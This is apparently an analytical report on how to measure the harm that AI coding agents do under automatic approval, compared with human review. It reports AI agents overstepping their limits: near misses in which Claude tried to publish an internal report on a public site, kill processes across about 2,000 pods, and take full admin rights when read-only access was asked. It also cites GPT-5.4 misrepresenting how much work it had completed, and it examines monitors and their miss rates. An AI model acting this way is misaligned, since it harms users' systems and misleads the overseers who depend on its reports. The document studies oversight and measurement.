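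The water organisation's three response times are also an incomplete measure of its SOC's performance. After the SOC had shut the red team out, staff who knew about the exercise gave the team access to a machine to let it continue. From there, the red team took control of the network and reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources. The defenders detected it again at a machine near the industrial control systems. So a SOC can stop phishing within minutes and still miss what an intruder does further inside the network.

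### MITRE's product tests

MITRE, a US non-profit, tests security products by imitating known attackers. The tests follow ATT&CK, its catalogue of attack techniques. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* explains why detecting every technique, which vendors like to advertise, may be a bad sign. Many techniques are also part of legitimate work, so raising an alert for each one could overwhelm users. A product can instead record the activity for later investigation.

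In 2024 MITRE began to track false positives as well as detections. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that MITRE generated harmless activity as background noise. After the first detection tests, vendors had a day to change their settings, which could include adding detection rules, and then took the tests again. Buyers should therefore look at the first results, because vendors won't get to adjust their settings and try again in a real attack.

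William Booth, who runs the MITRE ATT&CK evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors of ransomware* that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. If those rates are the shares of harmless and malicious activity flagged, these vendors' products were more likely to flag harmless activity than an attack, which is worse than flagging at random. Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation To The True Cost Of Alert Volumes* called some vendors' alert volumes "ridiculous" and found little true grouping of related alerts.

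ThreatDown, one of the participants, claims in its *2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation results* that its product raised 504 alerts, while the average for the 19 vendors was over 60,520. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a single product with a million alerts would lift the average above 52,000. A median would be more informative. ThreatDown also says that its product raised an alert at every step of the attack, and a low count means little without such a claim.

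In one test in the next round, three vendors blocked harmless activity, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. MITRE dropped another test because the attacker's actions were too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. That was fair to the vendors, but real SOCs have to make the same distinction, and the published results don't measure how well products do it. Fewer vendors than usual took part. MITRE doesn't rank the products, so buyers have to weigh detections against noise themselves. They also can't predict from the results how many false alarms they will get, because that depends on what their own staff do.

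### When outsiders notice first

If a bank, a government agency or the attacker tells an organisation about an intrusion, its own SOC either missed it or was slower to detect it. The security company Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) tracks how often this happens, drawing on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

| Who first told the organisation | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, ransomware only |
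|---|---|---|---|
| Its own people or systems | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

In 2025, organisations learned of 48% of these intrusions from someone else. This isn't a miss rate for SOCs in general. It overstates the rate for all intrusions because organisations that catch an intruder within minutes seldom need to hire Mandiant, but it also understates it because the data exclude intrusions nobody has discovered. The mix of attacks affects the figure too. Ransomware gangs announce themselves because they want money, so the share of intrusions revealed by attackers will rise in a year with more ransomware, even if detection stays the same.

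The improvement from 43% to 52% is encouraging, but the median time that intruders remained undetected rose from 11 to 14 days over the same period. The two figures are compatible because a SOC pushes the median up when it finds an intruder who has been inside for a year, and Mandiant observed that espionage groups and insiders were trying to stay hidden for as long as possible.

A single organisation has too few intrusions for a percentage like this to mean much. It can learn more by taking each intrusion that an outsider reported and tracing it through its own records. If the logs contain no trace of the intrusion, the organisation wasn't collecting the right data. If they contain the events but there was no alert, a rule was missing or someone had suppressed it. If there was an alert and an analyst or a program closed it, the fault lies in triage, and tuning the rules further will help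 only if the analyst was overloaded.

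## Estimating harm among actions nobody reviewed

A company may learn from its bank or the police that an attacker got in, but it may never hear that a coding agent deleted the wrong file. If an automatic approver lets a million actions run in a month, the direct way to estimate how many did harm is to review a sample of them. Lawyers have long done something similar when they search for relevant documents in collections too large to read in full.

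### The elusion test

In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the case. A company with millions of emails uses keywords or a trained model to pick out the ones likely to be relevant, and nobody reads the rest. Lawyers call the discarded pile the null set, and the share of it that is relevant is called elusion. Reviewers estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the null set and counting the relevant documents.

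In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether a drug company had to run this test on its own keyword search. The company objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it, and the court found the test reasonable and proportionate. The plaintiffs had asked for a sample that gives 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which takes 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes the field's "odd fixation" on that number.

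*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on the items a search selected can't put any useful limit on what the search missed. By the same reasoning, a team can read every action its approver blocked and still not know how much harm the approver allowed.

Relevant documents also get lost outside the null set, or discarded pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of legal-discovery specialists, describes a 2026 study in which a sample of the null set (an elusion sample) implied that the review had found 100% of the relevant documents. A blind expert check of the whole collection put the figure at 64%. Human reviewers had read relevant documents and marked them irrelevant, so those documents never entered the null set. Courts in two recent cases, one against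 Uber and one over insulin prices, refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

Both courts required samples from every pile, as Gilbert (2018) had already ordered in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. The piles have close equivalents for a coding agent.

| Pile in the court's protocol | Sample size | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the review marked relevant | 500 | Actions that the approver or a person blocked |
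| Documents a person read and marked irrelevant | 500 | Actions that a person approved |
| Documents the software excluded from reading | 2,000 | Actions that ran without a person looking |

An expert reads all 3,000 sampled actions, mixed together, without knowing which pile each came from or what anyone had decided about it. The number the expert judges harmful in each sample is then scaled up to the size of its pile.

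Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 5,000 are blocked, 20,000 are approved by a person and 975,000 run unreviewed. The unreviewed group has to include every action that ran without a person looking at it, such as commands inside the sandbox and file edits that skip the approver. If the expert finds 120 harmful actions in the blocked sample, 2 in the approved sample and 1 in the unreviewed sample, the estimated totals for the three groups are 1,200, 80 and about 490. The whole system's estimated catch rate is then 1,200 of about 1,770 harmful actions, or 68%.

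That figure depends heavily on the one harmful action in the unreviewed sample. If the sample had contained none, the estimate would be 94%, and with two it would be 53%. The court's sample sizes work much better where relevant documents are common than where harmful actions are rare.

Gilbert's order treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not proof of one, because the nature of the missed documents also matters. Similarly, an agent that missed one wiped database may have let through more harm than one that missed fifty misplaced files.

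### What a clean sample rules out

If a share p of the unreviewed actions is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen actions are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. The exact formula gives nearly the same answer. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that 2,995 clean items are enough to put the bound below 0.1%.

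| Actions read, all harmless | 95% upper bound | Harmful actions still possible per million | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 5,000 hours |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number may be zero. If the sample contains one harmful action, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

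A bound of 0.1% may be no evidence that the approver works. If 1 in 1,000 of the agent's actions is harmful before any check, an approver that allows everything also leaves 0.1%. It would pass a test of 3,000 actions 5% of the time, and an approver that misses half of the harmful actions would pass 22% of the time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about document searches. If 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that the relevant documents the search missed make up at most 0.5% of the collection, the search may still have missed half of the relevant documents.

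The formula also assumes that the sampled actions are independent. Suppose the 3,000 actions come from 60 sessions, 50 from each, and an agent that misunderstands its task does harm throughout the session. The team then effectively has 60 independent samples, and the bound is about 5%. Drawing each action from a different session avoids most of this problem.

Teams can also bias their estimate by sampling until they get a result they like. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice called "accept on zero", in which lawyers sample the discarded documents, retrain the software if they find anything relevant, and repeat until a sample contains nothing relevant. If retraining doesn't help and 0.1% of the discarded documents are still relevant, a team that draws up to five samples of 3,000 has a 23% chance of getting one with nothing relevant. Teams should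 set the sample size and the number of attempts in advance.

### Reading the risky actions more often

A purely random sample consists mostly of actions that couldn't have done much damage. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, a million unreviewed actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones, and a random sample of 3,000 actions would include about 24 of them. Even if all 24 were harmless, about 940 of the 8,000 could still be harmful.

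If a team instead reads 1,500 irreversible and 1,500 reversible actions and finds no harm, the bound on harmful irreversible actions falls to about 16. The bound on harmful reversible actions doubles from about 1,000 to about 2,000, but most teams would probably accept this, since someone can undo those actions.

If the sample does contain harm, the team has to weight each finding by the number of actions it represents. Each irreversible action in the sample represents 5.3 actions (8,000/1,500), and each reversible one represents 661 (992,000/1,500). If the reader finds three harmful irreversible actions and one harmful reversible action, the estimate is 3 × 5.3 + 1 × 661, or about 677 harmful actions per million. Dividing the four findings by 3,000 without weights would give 1,333 per million, nearly twice as many.

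Pinterest has used a finer version of this method every day for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The chance of picking an item is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from a safety model. Dividing each finding by the item's chance of being picked then corrects for this uneven sampling. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as same-sized samples weighted by views alone.

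The risk score can be wrong without biasing the estimate, because it only affects which actions are read. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate in a simulation, the average estimate barely changed, but the confidence interval widened by 63%. Relying more heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few unlikely findings then carried very large weights.

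A team shouldn't take its risk scores from the approver it is testing, because that approver considered the harmful actions it let through safe, so the team would seldom read them. Every action also needs some chance of being selected, which Pinterest ensures by adding a small constant to each score.

Even with risk-weighted sampling, a strong guarantee requires reading many actions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit able to rule out m missed items in a pool of N requires reading on the order of N/m items, even if the audit adapts as it goes. Ruling out ten harmful actions in a million therefore requires on the order of 100,000 readings.

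### When the auditor makes mistakes

Few teams can pay people to read 300,000 actions, so a model will probably do most of the reading. A model that misses some harm weakens the bound. If it recognises a share a of the harmful actions in the sample, a clean result gives an upper bound of about:

3 / (a × n)

With a = 0.5, a clean sample of 3,000 leaves room for 2,000 harmful actions per million instead of 1,000.

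In this estimate, a should be the auditor's catch rate on harmful actions that the approver allowed. An auditor that catches 90% of all harmful actions might catch only 20% of the ones the approver allowed, particularly if both systems use the same model and make the same mistakes. The bound would then be five times as high as the simple formula gives. Seeded tests can help measure a if the test items are harmful actions that the approver let through. The auditor should also see what each action changed, not only the command.

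False alarms are the bigger problem when estimating a low rate, as they are for intrusion detectors. If 10 actions per million are harmful, an auditor that catches 80% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will flag about 1,008 actions per million, of which 8 are harmful. In principle, a team can subtract the expected false alarms and scale up the rest to account for missed harm, as Dobi and colleagues do when false alarms become significant. But at rates this low, it would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a few actions per million. It is easier to have a person check the flags. A sample of 300,000 actions would produce about 300 flags, which one person could read in a day or two.

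Williams, Sheahan and colleagues carried out an audit of roughly this size at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Models graded about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and looked for new kinds. GPT-5.4 misrepresented how much work it had completed in about 259 of every 100,000 turns. The traffic excluded Codex, so this isn't a rate for coding agents.

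The team also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be without the audit finding it. Their threshold was 29 per million, compared with about 4 per million from the rule of three (3/n), because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The higher figure seems more realistic when the kind of misbehaviour isn't known in advance.

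Whoever defines harm can influence the measured rate. YouTube estimates what Google's *Transparency Report* calls the Violative View Rate by sampling views and having reviewers judge the videos. The NZ Herald objected that YouTube itself decides what counts as a violation, so the rate may fall if the company finds fewer violations. A developer that grades its own approver has the same conflict of interest, and an outside auditor could reduce it by regrading some of the sample.

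### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic has published a comparison of harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode. Anthropic used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured severity from 0, a fully reversible action in the local workspace, to 10, irreversible harm to a whole company. A 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could leave out harm the user had requested. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at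 every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is useful evidence because it comes from people's own projects, unlike the study with paid testers. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the share of all sessions with serious harm also depends on how many sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode, flagged equally often | Auto mode, flagged three times as often |
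|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 24 (2.4%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Auto mode looks safer in the published percentages either way, but it had more harmful sessions in the last column. It breaks even if its sessions are flagged about 2.6 times as often as the sessions it is compared with. Auto mode sessions could well trigger more flags if they run longer and contain more actions. The pipeline might also flag them less often, which would make auto mode's advantage larger than it looks.

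Both figures omit harm in sessions that the pipeline didn't flag. If the pipeline detects harm better in one mode than in the other, the comparison is biased, and regrading flagged sessions would not reveal the bias.

The two groups of users probably differed too, because auto mode wasn't yet the default and its users had chosen it. Anthropic advised users to review high-stakes production changes by hand, so those who followed that advice would have had more chances to do production-level damage in manual mode, whichever mode was safer for a given task.

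To settle the matter, Anthropic would need to publish the number of sessions in each mode, the share flagged, and the results of grading a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode. The grader shouldn't know the mode. The samples would have to be large. With 1% of sessions flagged in both modes, the gap in the table is 39 harmful sessions per 100,000. If the grader found no harm in 3,000 unflagged sessions per mode, the rate of missed harm could still be as high as about 100 per 100,000. With 30,000 sessions per mode, that limit falls to about 10, which is too low to reverse the result. Matching sessions by task would help account for differences between users.

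### Fewer harmful actions, larger loss

A count of harmful actions treats a misplaced file and a deleted database as equal. A severity-weighted loss multiplies the number of harmful actions at each level of severity by what one such action costs, and adds up the results:

loss = (number of minor harms × cost of each) + (number of serious harms × cost of each) + …

In this invented example, a minor harm takes an hour to repair and a serious one takes 100 hours. They might score 1 and 7 on Anthropic's scale.

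| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harms | 19 | 5 |
| Serious harms | 1 | 3 |
| All harmful actions | 20 | 8 |
| Sum of severity scores | 26 | 26 |
| Loss in hours | 119 | 305 |

Harmful actions fall by 60%, but the total loss rises to about 2.6 times what it was. An approver could cause this by blocking careless deletions but allowing uploads that a person would have questioned. Adding up severity scores hides the increase in loss, because a 7 is far more than seven times as bad as a 1. A team therefore has to convert the scores into hours or money before adding them.

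A severity-weighted loss is very noisy because a few serious cases dominate it. If the change had no effect on serious harm and four serious cases occurred, at least three of them would still occur under the new system 31% of the time. Estimates from a sample that includes many high-risk actions vary less than a comparison of the incidents that happened to occur in two months. Reporting each severity level separately also lets readers apply their own weights.

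### Harm too rare to sample

The largest part of the expected loss may come from events too rare to show up in a sample. A disaster that costs $50 million and happens once in 10 million actions adds $5 to the expected loss of every action, while a $100 mistake in every thousandth action adds 10 cents. A sample of 3,000 actions has a 99.97% chance of containing no such disaster, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the risk is absent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that for any fixed number of trials, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is uninformative. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

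Researchers have proposed several ways around this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between sampling ordinary use, which gives the right frequencies but too few rare events, and red-teaming, which finds those events by departing from ordinary use and so can't show how often they occur there.

Importance sampling is meant to estimate the rate of rare harms with fewer runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then reweights the results to estimate the original model's rate. For instance, if the altered model produces a certain harmful output 10,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth. A hundred occurrences in 10,000 runs would then imply a rate of one in a million for the original model. Measuring that rate directly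 would take millions of runs.

The method estimates how often a model fails in the situations someone gives it, so it misses any that nobody thought of. The altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. For the worst outcomes, limiting what the agent can reach will reassure a team more than any estimate of how rarely it will fail.

### Incident logs, reversals and near misses

Most teams already have an incident log and will be tempted to use it instead of a sample. But the number of entries depends on people as well as on the agent:

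reported incidents = harmful actions × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it

Suppose an agent does harm 20 times a month, and its users notice half of the cases and report 60% of those. The log shows 6 incidents. The team then switches to automatic approval. Harm rises by half, to 30 cases a month, but users now notice only 10% of them. If they still report 60% of the cases they notice, the log shows about 2 incidents, roughly two-thirds fewer than before.

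According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises against using the rate of spontaneous reports to work out how common a side effect is. For effects that never appeared in trials, it recommends the rule of three. Dobi and colleagues found that the measured share of harmful views correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

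OpenAI has some evidence that its staff under-report incidents. According to IT Brief UK, the company's automated monitor of internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported and found further incidents. The overlap is encouraging, but it shows only that the monitor detects the kind of problem people notice. The strength of that evidence also depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, the monitor could still be missing up to about 10% of such cases.

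Reversals, such as restored backups and undone code changes, can reveal harm without anyone filing a report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a related method at OpenAI, in which a reasoning model looks for signs of misbehaviour in users' responses. Both signals can uncover problems that nobody had thought to look for. However, they are poor measures of how often harm occurs, because people also undo harmless work they dislike, and some harms, such as leaks, can't be undone.

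*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach in which researchers follow a defined group of agents over time, as they follow patients who take a newly approved drug. They check every agent in the group, so the count of harms doesn't depend on who complains. So far the design has produced results only in a virtual world, and those results don't show how often deployed agents do harm.

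A near miss is a harmful action that a check stopped in time. Anthropic describes three from its own use of auto mode. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control.

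The number of near misses is hard to interpret because it can fall when the check gets worse. If an approver catches 90 of 100 harmful attempts, there are 90 near misses and 10 harmful actions. If the approver catches only 60, near misses fall to 60 and harmful actions rise to 40.

Near misses are more useful as a guide to what to sample. After the attempt to publish the report, for example, a team could read a large share of the approved uploads to public sites from the same month. If the approver stopped one such upload and allowed five others, the team would learn about those five before an outsider did.

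## Choosing the comparison and counting exposure

A team that has estimated how much harm its automatic approver lets through needs to choose a comparison: a person who reads every request carefully, the way most people answer requests, or no review at all. The same approver can look much better or worse depending on that choice. Even an approver that does better than the comparison can lead to more harm in total if the agent does far more work once it stops waiting for people.

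### Careful review, typical review and no review

Anthropic has used all three comparisons for auto mode. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions, which means no review. The March 2026 engineering post acknowledged that it might be a regression for someone who carefully approves every action. In August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, it said it had tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts".

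A hypothetical company shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Its agents propose 1,000 harmful actions a year: 250 to people who have switched the checks off, 650 to typical reviewers and 100 to careful reviewers. Typical reviewers miss 86.4%, the same rate as Anthropic's paid testers. Careful reviewers are assumed to miss 10%, because nobody has measured their rate. The approver misses either 11%, its rate on the commands those testers saw, or 54%, its rate on the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues collected.

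| Who reviewed before | Harmful actions proposed | Let through before | Let through by the approver at 11% | Let through by the approver at 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 250 | 250 | 28 | 135 |
| Typical reviewers | 650 | 562 | 72 | 351 |
| Careful reviewers | 100 | 10 | 11 | 54 |
| Whole company | 1,000 | 822 | 110 | 540 |

The company gains overall in both cases. But at a 54% miss rate, the careful reviewers' projects suffer more than five times as much harm as before, which the company-wide total doesn't show. If those reviewers are careful because they look after the customer database, the company could lose more than it gains.

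### What people do with their prompts

Many Claude Code users already reviewed little of what it did. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 49.5% of active command-line users had set their own rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used the mode that skips checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

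The 62% is the least informative of these figures, because someone who once silenced `npm test` counts the same as someone who never sees a prompt. The 49.5% also includes narrow rules. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether its 5% and 43% for the broad rules are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so between 24% and 48% of users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. The share of sessions is the most useful figure for choosing a baseline, though some of those sessions may have run inside a container, where the agent could do little damage.

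Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits at OpenAI, and add that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they are tired, lack expertise or both. The post gives no percentages, so it supports Anthropic's account of what people do but isn't evidence of how often they do it.

### Whether habits make a fair baseline

The case for comparing an approver with users' actual behaviour is that a check only protects people if someone carries it out. If the hypothetical company rejected the approver for being worse than careful review, its other users wouldn't become careful and would keep letting through 812 harmful actions a year.

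One objection to using people's actual responses to prompts as the baseline is that those responses depend partly on the prompts, which the developer designed. Anthropic says Claude Code's prompts required people to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. A developer whose prompts nobody reads has created a weak baseline for its own replacement product.

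Anthropic could have compared auto mode with fewer, better permission prompts. Its sandbox had already cut the number of prompts by 84%, and the rest could have varied in appearance or shown what a command would change. The August study had no group of testers who worked with this setup.

To match auto mode on clearly dangerous commands, redesigned prompts would have to get people to catch 89% of them instead of 13.6%. That looks out of reach, since testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. On out-of-scope actions, people would need to catch only 46%. Users know which files they meant, so a good prompt might well beat auto mode there.

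Typical review therefore seems the right comparison for deciding whether to move today's users to an approver, but it sets too low a bar for judging whether the approver is the best thing a developer could build.

The baseline can also differ between tasks for the same person. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, who prefers auto mode to both manual prompts and skipping permissions. When a session touches production infrastructure, he goes back to verifying each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all of his own coding but checks what Claude writes about colleagues' pull requests before it goes out. For those tasks, an approver would replace careful review. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so other users may be less selective.

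Regulators of self-driving cars have chosen a stricter comparison than the average driver. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). New UN regulations require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). A stricter standard makes sense where mistakes hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and some agents' mistakes do. For example, a programmer who lets an agent act freely on a shared server also risks other people's work.

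### How much more work agents do

Exposure is the number of chances for harm, such as the number of actions an agent takes. Two published figures suggest that auto mode increases it. At business customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

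Neither figure establishes that auto mode increased users' output. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 25% compares users with their colleagues or with their own earlier output. The people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive than their colleagues, and better models could explain some of any rise over their earlier output.

Car safety research has had the same problem. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) studied Nissan Rogues with a system that steers within the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. These cars had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and also had fewer than Rogues with only automatic braking. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system, and the differences between the groups were greatest in the dark. Rogues with the system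 were also more likely to have good headlights, which probably explains part of the gap.

Anthropic could run a similar check on its 25% figure. If auto mode users also submit more pull requests that they wrote without Claude Code, something about the users explains at least part of the difference.

The ninefold figure has a different problem, which is that uninterrupted working time can increase even if the agent does exactly the same work. If a 90-minute job has a prompt every 10 minutes, removing all the prompts lets the agent work for 90 minutes without interruption, nine times as long as before, while taking the same actions. People may also choose auto mode for long jobs and manual approval for short, delicate ones, which would widen the gap.

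Run length was already changing before auto mode existed. Anthropic's autonomy study found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then declined somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Time is also a poor measure of how many actions an agent takes, because a faster model does more in a minute and an agent can split its work among several helpers running at once.

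### Risk per action, per task and per month

Suppose an agent completes 40 tasks a month under typical review, each task takes 50 actions, and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. The team then switches to an approver that misses 54% of harmful actions. It also starts giving the agent 50 tasks a month, and each takes 100 actions because the tasks are more ambitious.

| | Typical review | Approver | Change |
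|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per month | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 times as many |
| Expected misses per 1,000 actions | 0.86 | 0.54 | 38% fewer |
| Expected misses per 100 tasks | 4.3 | 5.4 | 25% more |
| Expected misses per month | 1.7 | 2.7 | 56% more |

All three rates are correct. Risk per action is the right one for judging the approver, since it doesn't depend on how much work people give the agent. Someone deciding whether to hand over a particular job needs the risk per task, which rises quickly with the length of the task. At the approver's rate in the table, an overnight run of 1,000 actions has about a 42% chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.99946^1,000, if the misses are independent). The company that pays for the damage needs the monthly total.

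That total can still mislead if the extra work replaces something riskier. If people would otherwise have done the additional ten tasks by hand, the comparison should include the mistakes they would have made. The British Act addresses this with a second requirement. According to Lewis Silkin, the principles must also aim for road safety in Great Britain to be better with self-driving vehicles than without them. This requirement covers both how far the vehicles travel and the journeys they replace.

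Someone who looks only at a rate can miss a large rise in the total. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) reports that road deaths in Texas rose 19.5% from 2010 to 2018, while the distance people drove rose 20.39%. Deaths per mile therefore fell by less than 1%.

The researchers estimated the effects of driver-assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, on accidents and on distance driven separately, rather than using accidents per mile as their outcome. If the systems lead people to drive more, they change both the number of accidents and the number of miles, and the rate can't separate the two effects. A study of auto mode could likewise estimate its effects on harmful actions and on total actions separately.

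### The break-even point

How much more can an agent do before a better approver stops reducing harm? If the base rate and the severity stay the same, total harm is equal before and after when:

actions after ÷ actions before = reviewer's miss rate ÷ approver's miss rate

| What the approver replaces | Break-even if the approver misses 11% | Break-even if it misses 54% |
|---|---|---|
| No review (misses 100%) | 9.1 times as many actions | 1.9 times |
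| Typical review (misses 86.4%) | 7.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Careful review (assumed to miss 10%) | 0.9 times | 0.2 times |

The agent could take almost eight times as many actions before an approver that misses 11% of harm let through as much harm as typical human review did. With an approver that misses 54%, the agent could take only 60% more actions. Both approvers let through more harm than a careful reviewer if the agent takes the same number of actions as before, and the one that misses 11% matches the careful reviewer only if the agent takes about 9% fewer.

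This calculation is only an illustration, because the rates come from different tests. The 86.4% and the 11% refer to the same commands, all clearly dangerous. The 54% is the approver's miss rate on 24 actions that overstepped a limit the user often hadn't stated, and nobody has tested people on those actions. If people also missed 54% of them, the break-even would be 1 instead of 1.6. The approver's results also varied when it judged the 24 actions again, enough to put the break-even anywhere between 1.3 and 2.1.

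If actions rose by 25%, matching the rise in pull requests, the increase would be within both margins for typical review. Total misses would fall by 84% with the better approver and 22% with the worse one. The ninefold figure measures the time between interruptions, so it should not go into the formula, where it would exceed both margins.

The working habits Zhou describes fall between those two figures. He opens three or four sessions in parallel, and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A developer who went from supervising one session for six hours a day to running four for six hours, plus one overnight for seven, would increase the agent's working time from 6 hours to 31, or about 5.2 times as much. If the number of actions per hour stayed the same, harm would fall by about a third with an approver that misses 11%, and more than triple with one that misses 54%.

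The formula also holds only if the additional work is as safe as the old work. If users give the agent harder jobs and the share of harmful actions doubles, every break-even figure halves. For typical review, 7.9 falls to 3.9 and 1.6 falls to 0.8, so the worse approver would do worse than break-even even with no increase in the number of actions.

### Whether people take more risks when they feel protected

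According to the theory of risk compensation, people who feel safer behave more dangerously, which cancels some or all of the protection. The economist Sam Peltzman made the argument famous in 1975, when he concluded that drivers had offset the benefit of US car safety standards by driving more intensively. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV-prevention drugs, says his results have since proved wrong, but researchers still disagree about the general theory.

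Some later evidence supports it. In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, even though safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire them. They suggest that drivers used the additional safety to make faster trips.

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down for traffic, gives more direct evidence about behaviour. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) reports on a four-week study of 40 Boston-area drivers, who were 24% more likely to speed on limited-access highways when they used the system, alone or with automatic lane centering. In 55 mph zones, speeders went a little over 1 mph faster with the system than without it. That raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, according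 to a common formula. But the study didn't look at crashes, and the system also keeps a longer distance from the car in front, so driving with it could still be safer overall.

The response may also depend on the person. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched a year of speeding tickets in Israel with 2.6 million cars. Car models with warning systems had more speeding tickets. When the researchers accounted for parking tickets, as a sign that drivers tend to break rules, the link remained only among models whose drivers got parking tickets. The data cover car models and a single year, so they can't show that any driver sped up after getting a warning system.

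Most studies of bicycle helmets do not support risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 gave it no support, 3 were mixed and 2 supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory. One of them, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), had people wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap, and found that those with the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task. Only three of the 23 studies observed the same cyclists without a helmet and then with one, and none of those three supported risk compensation.

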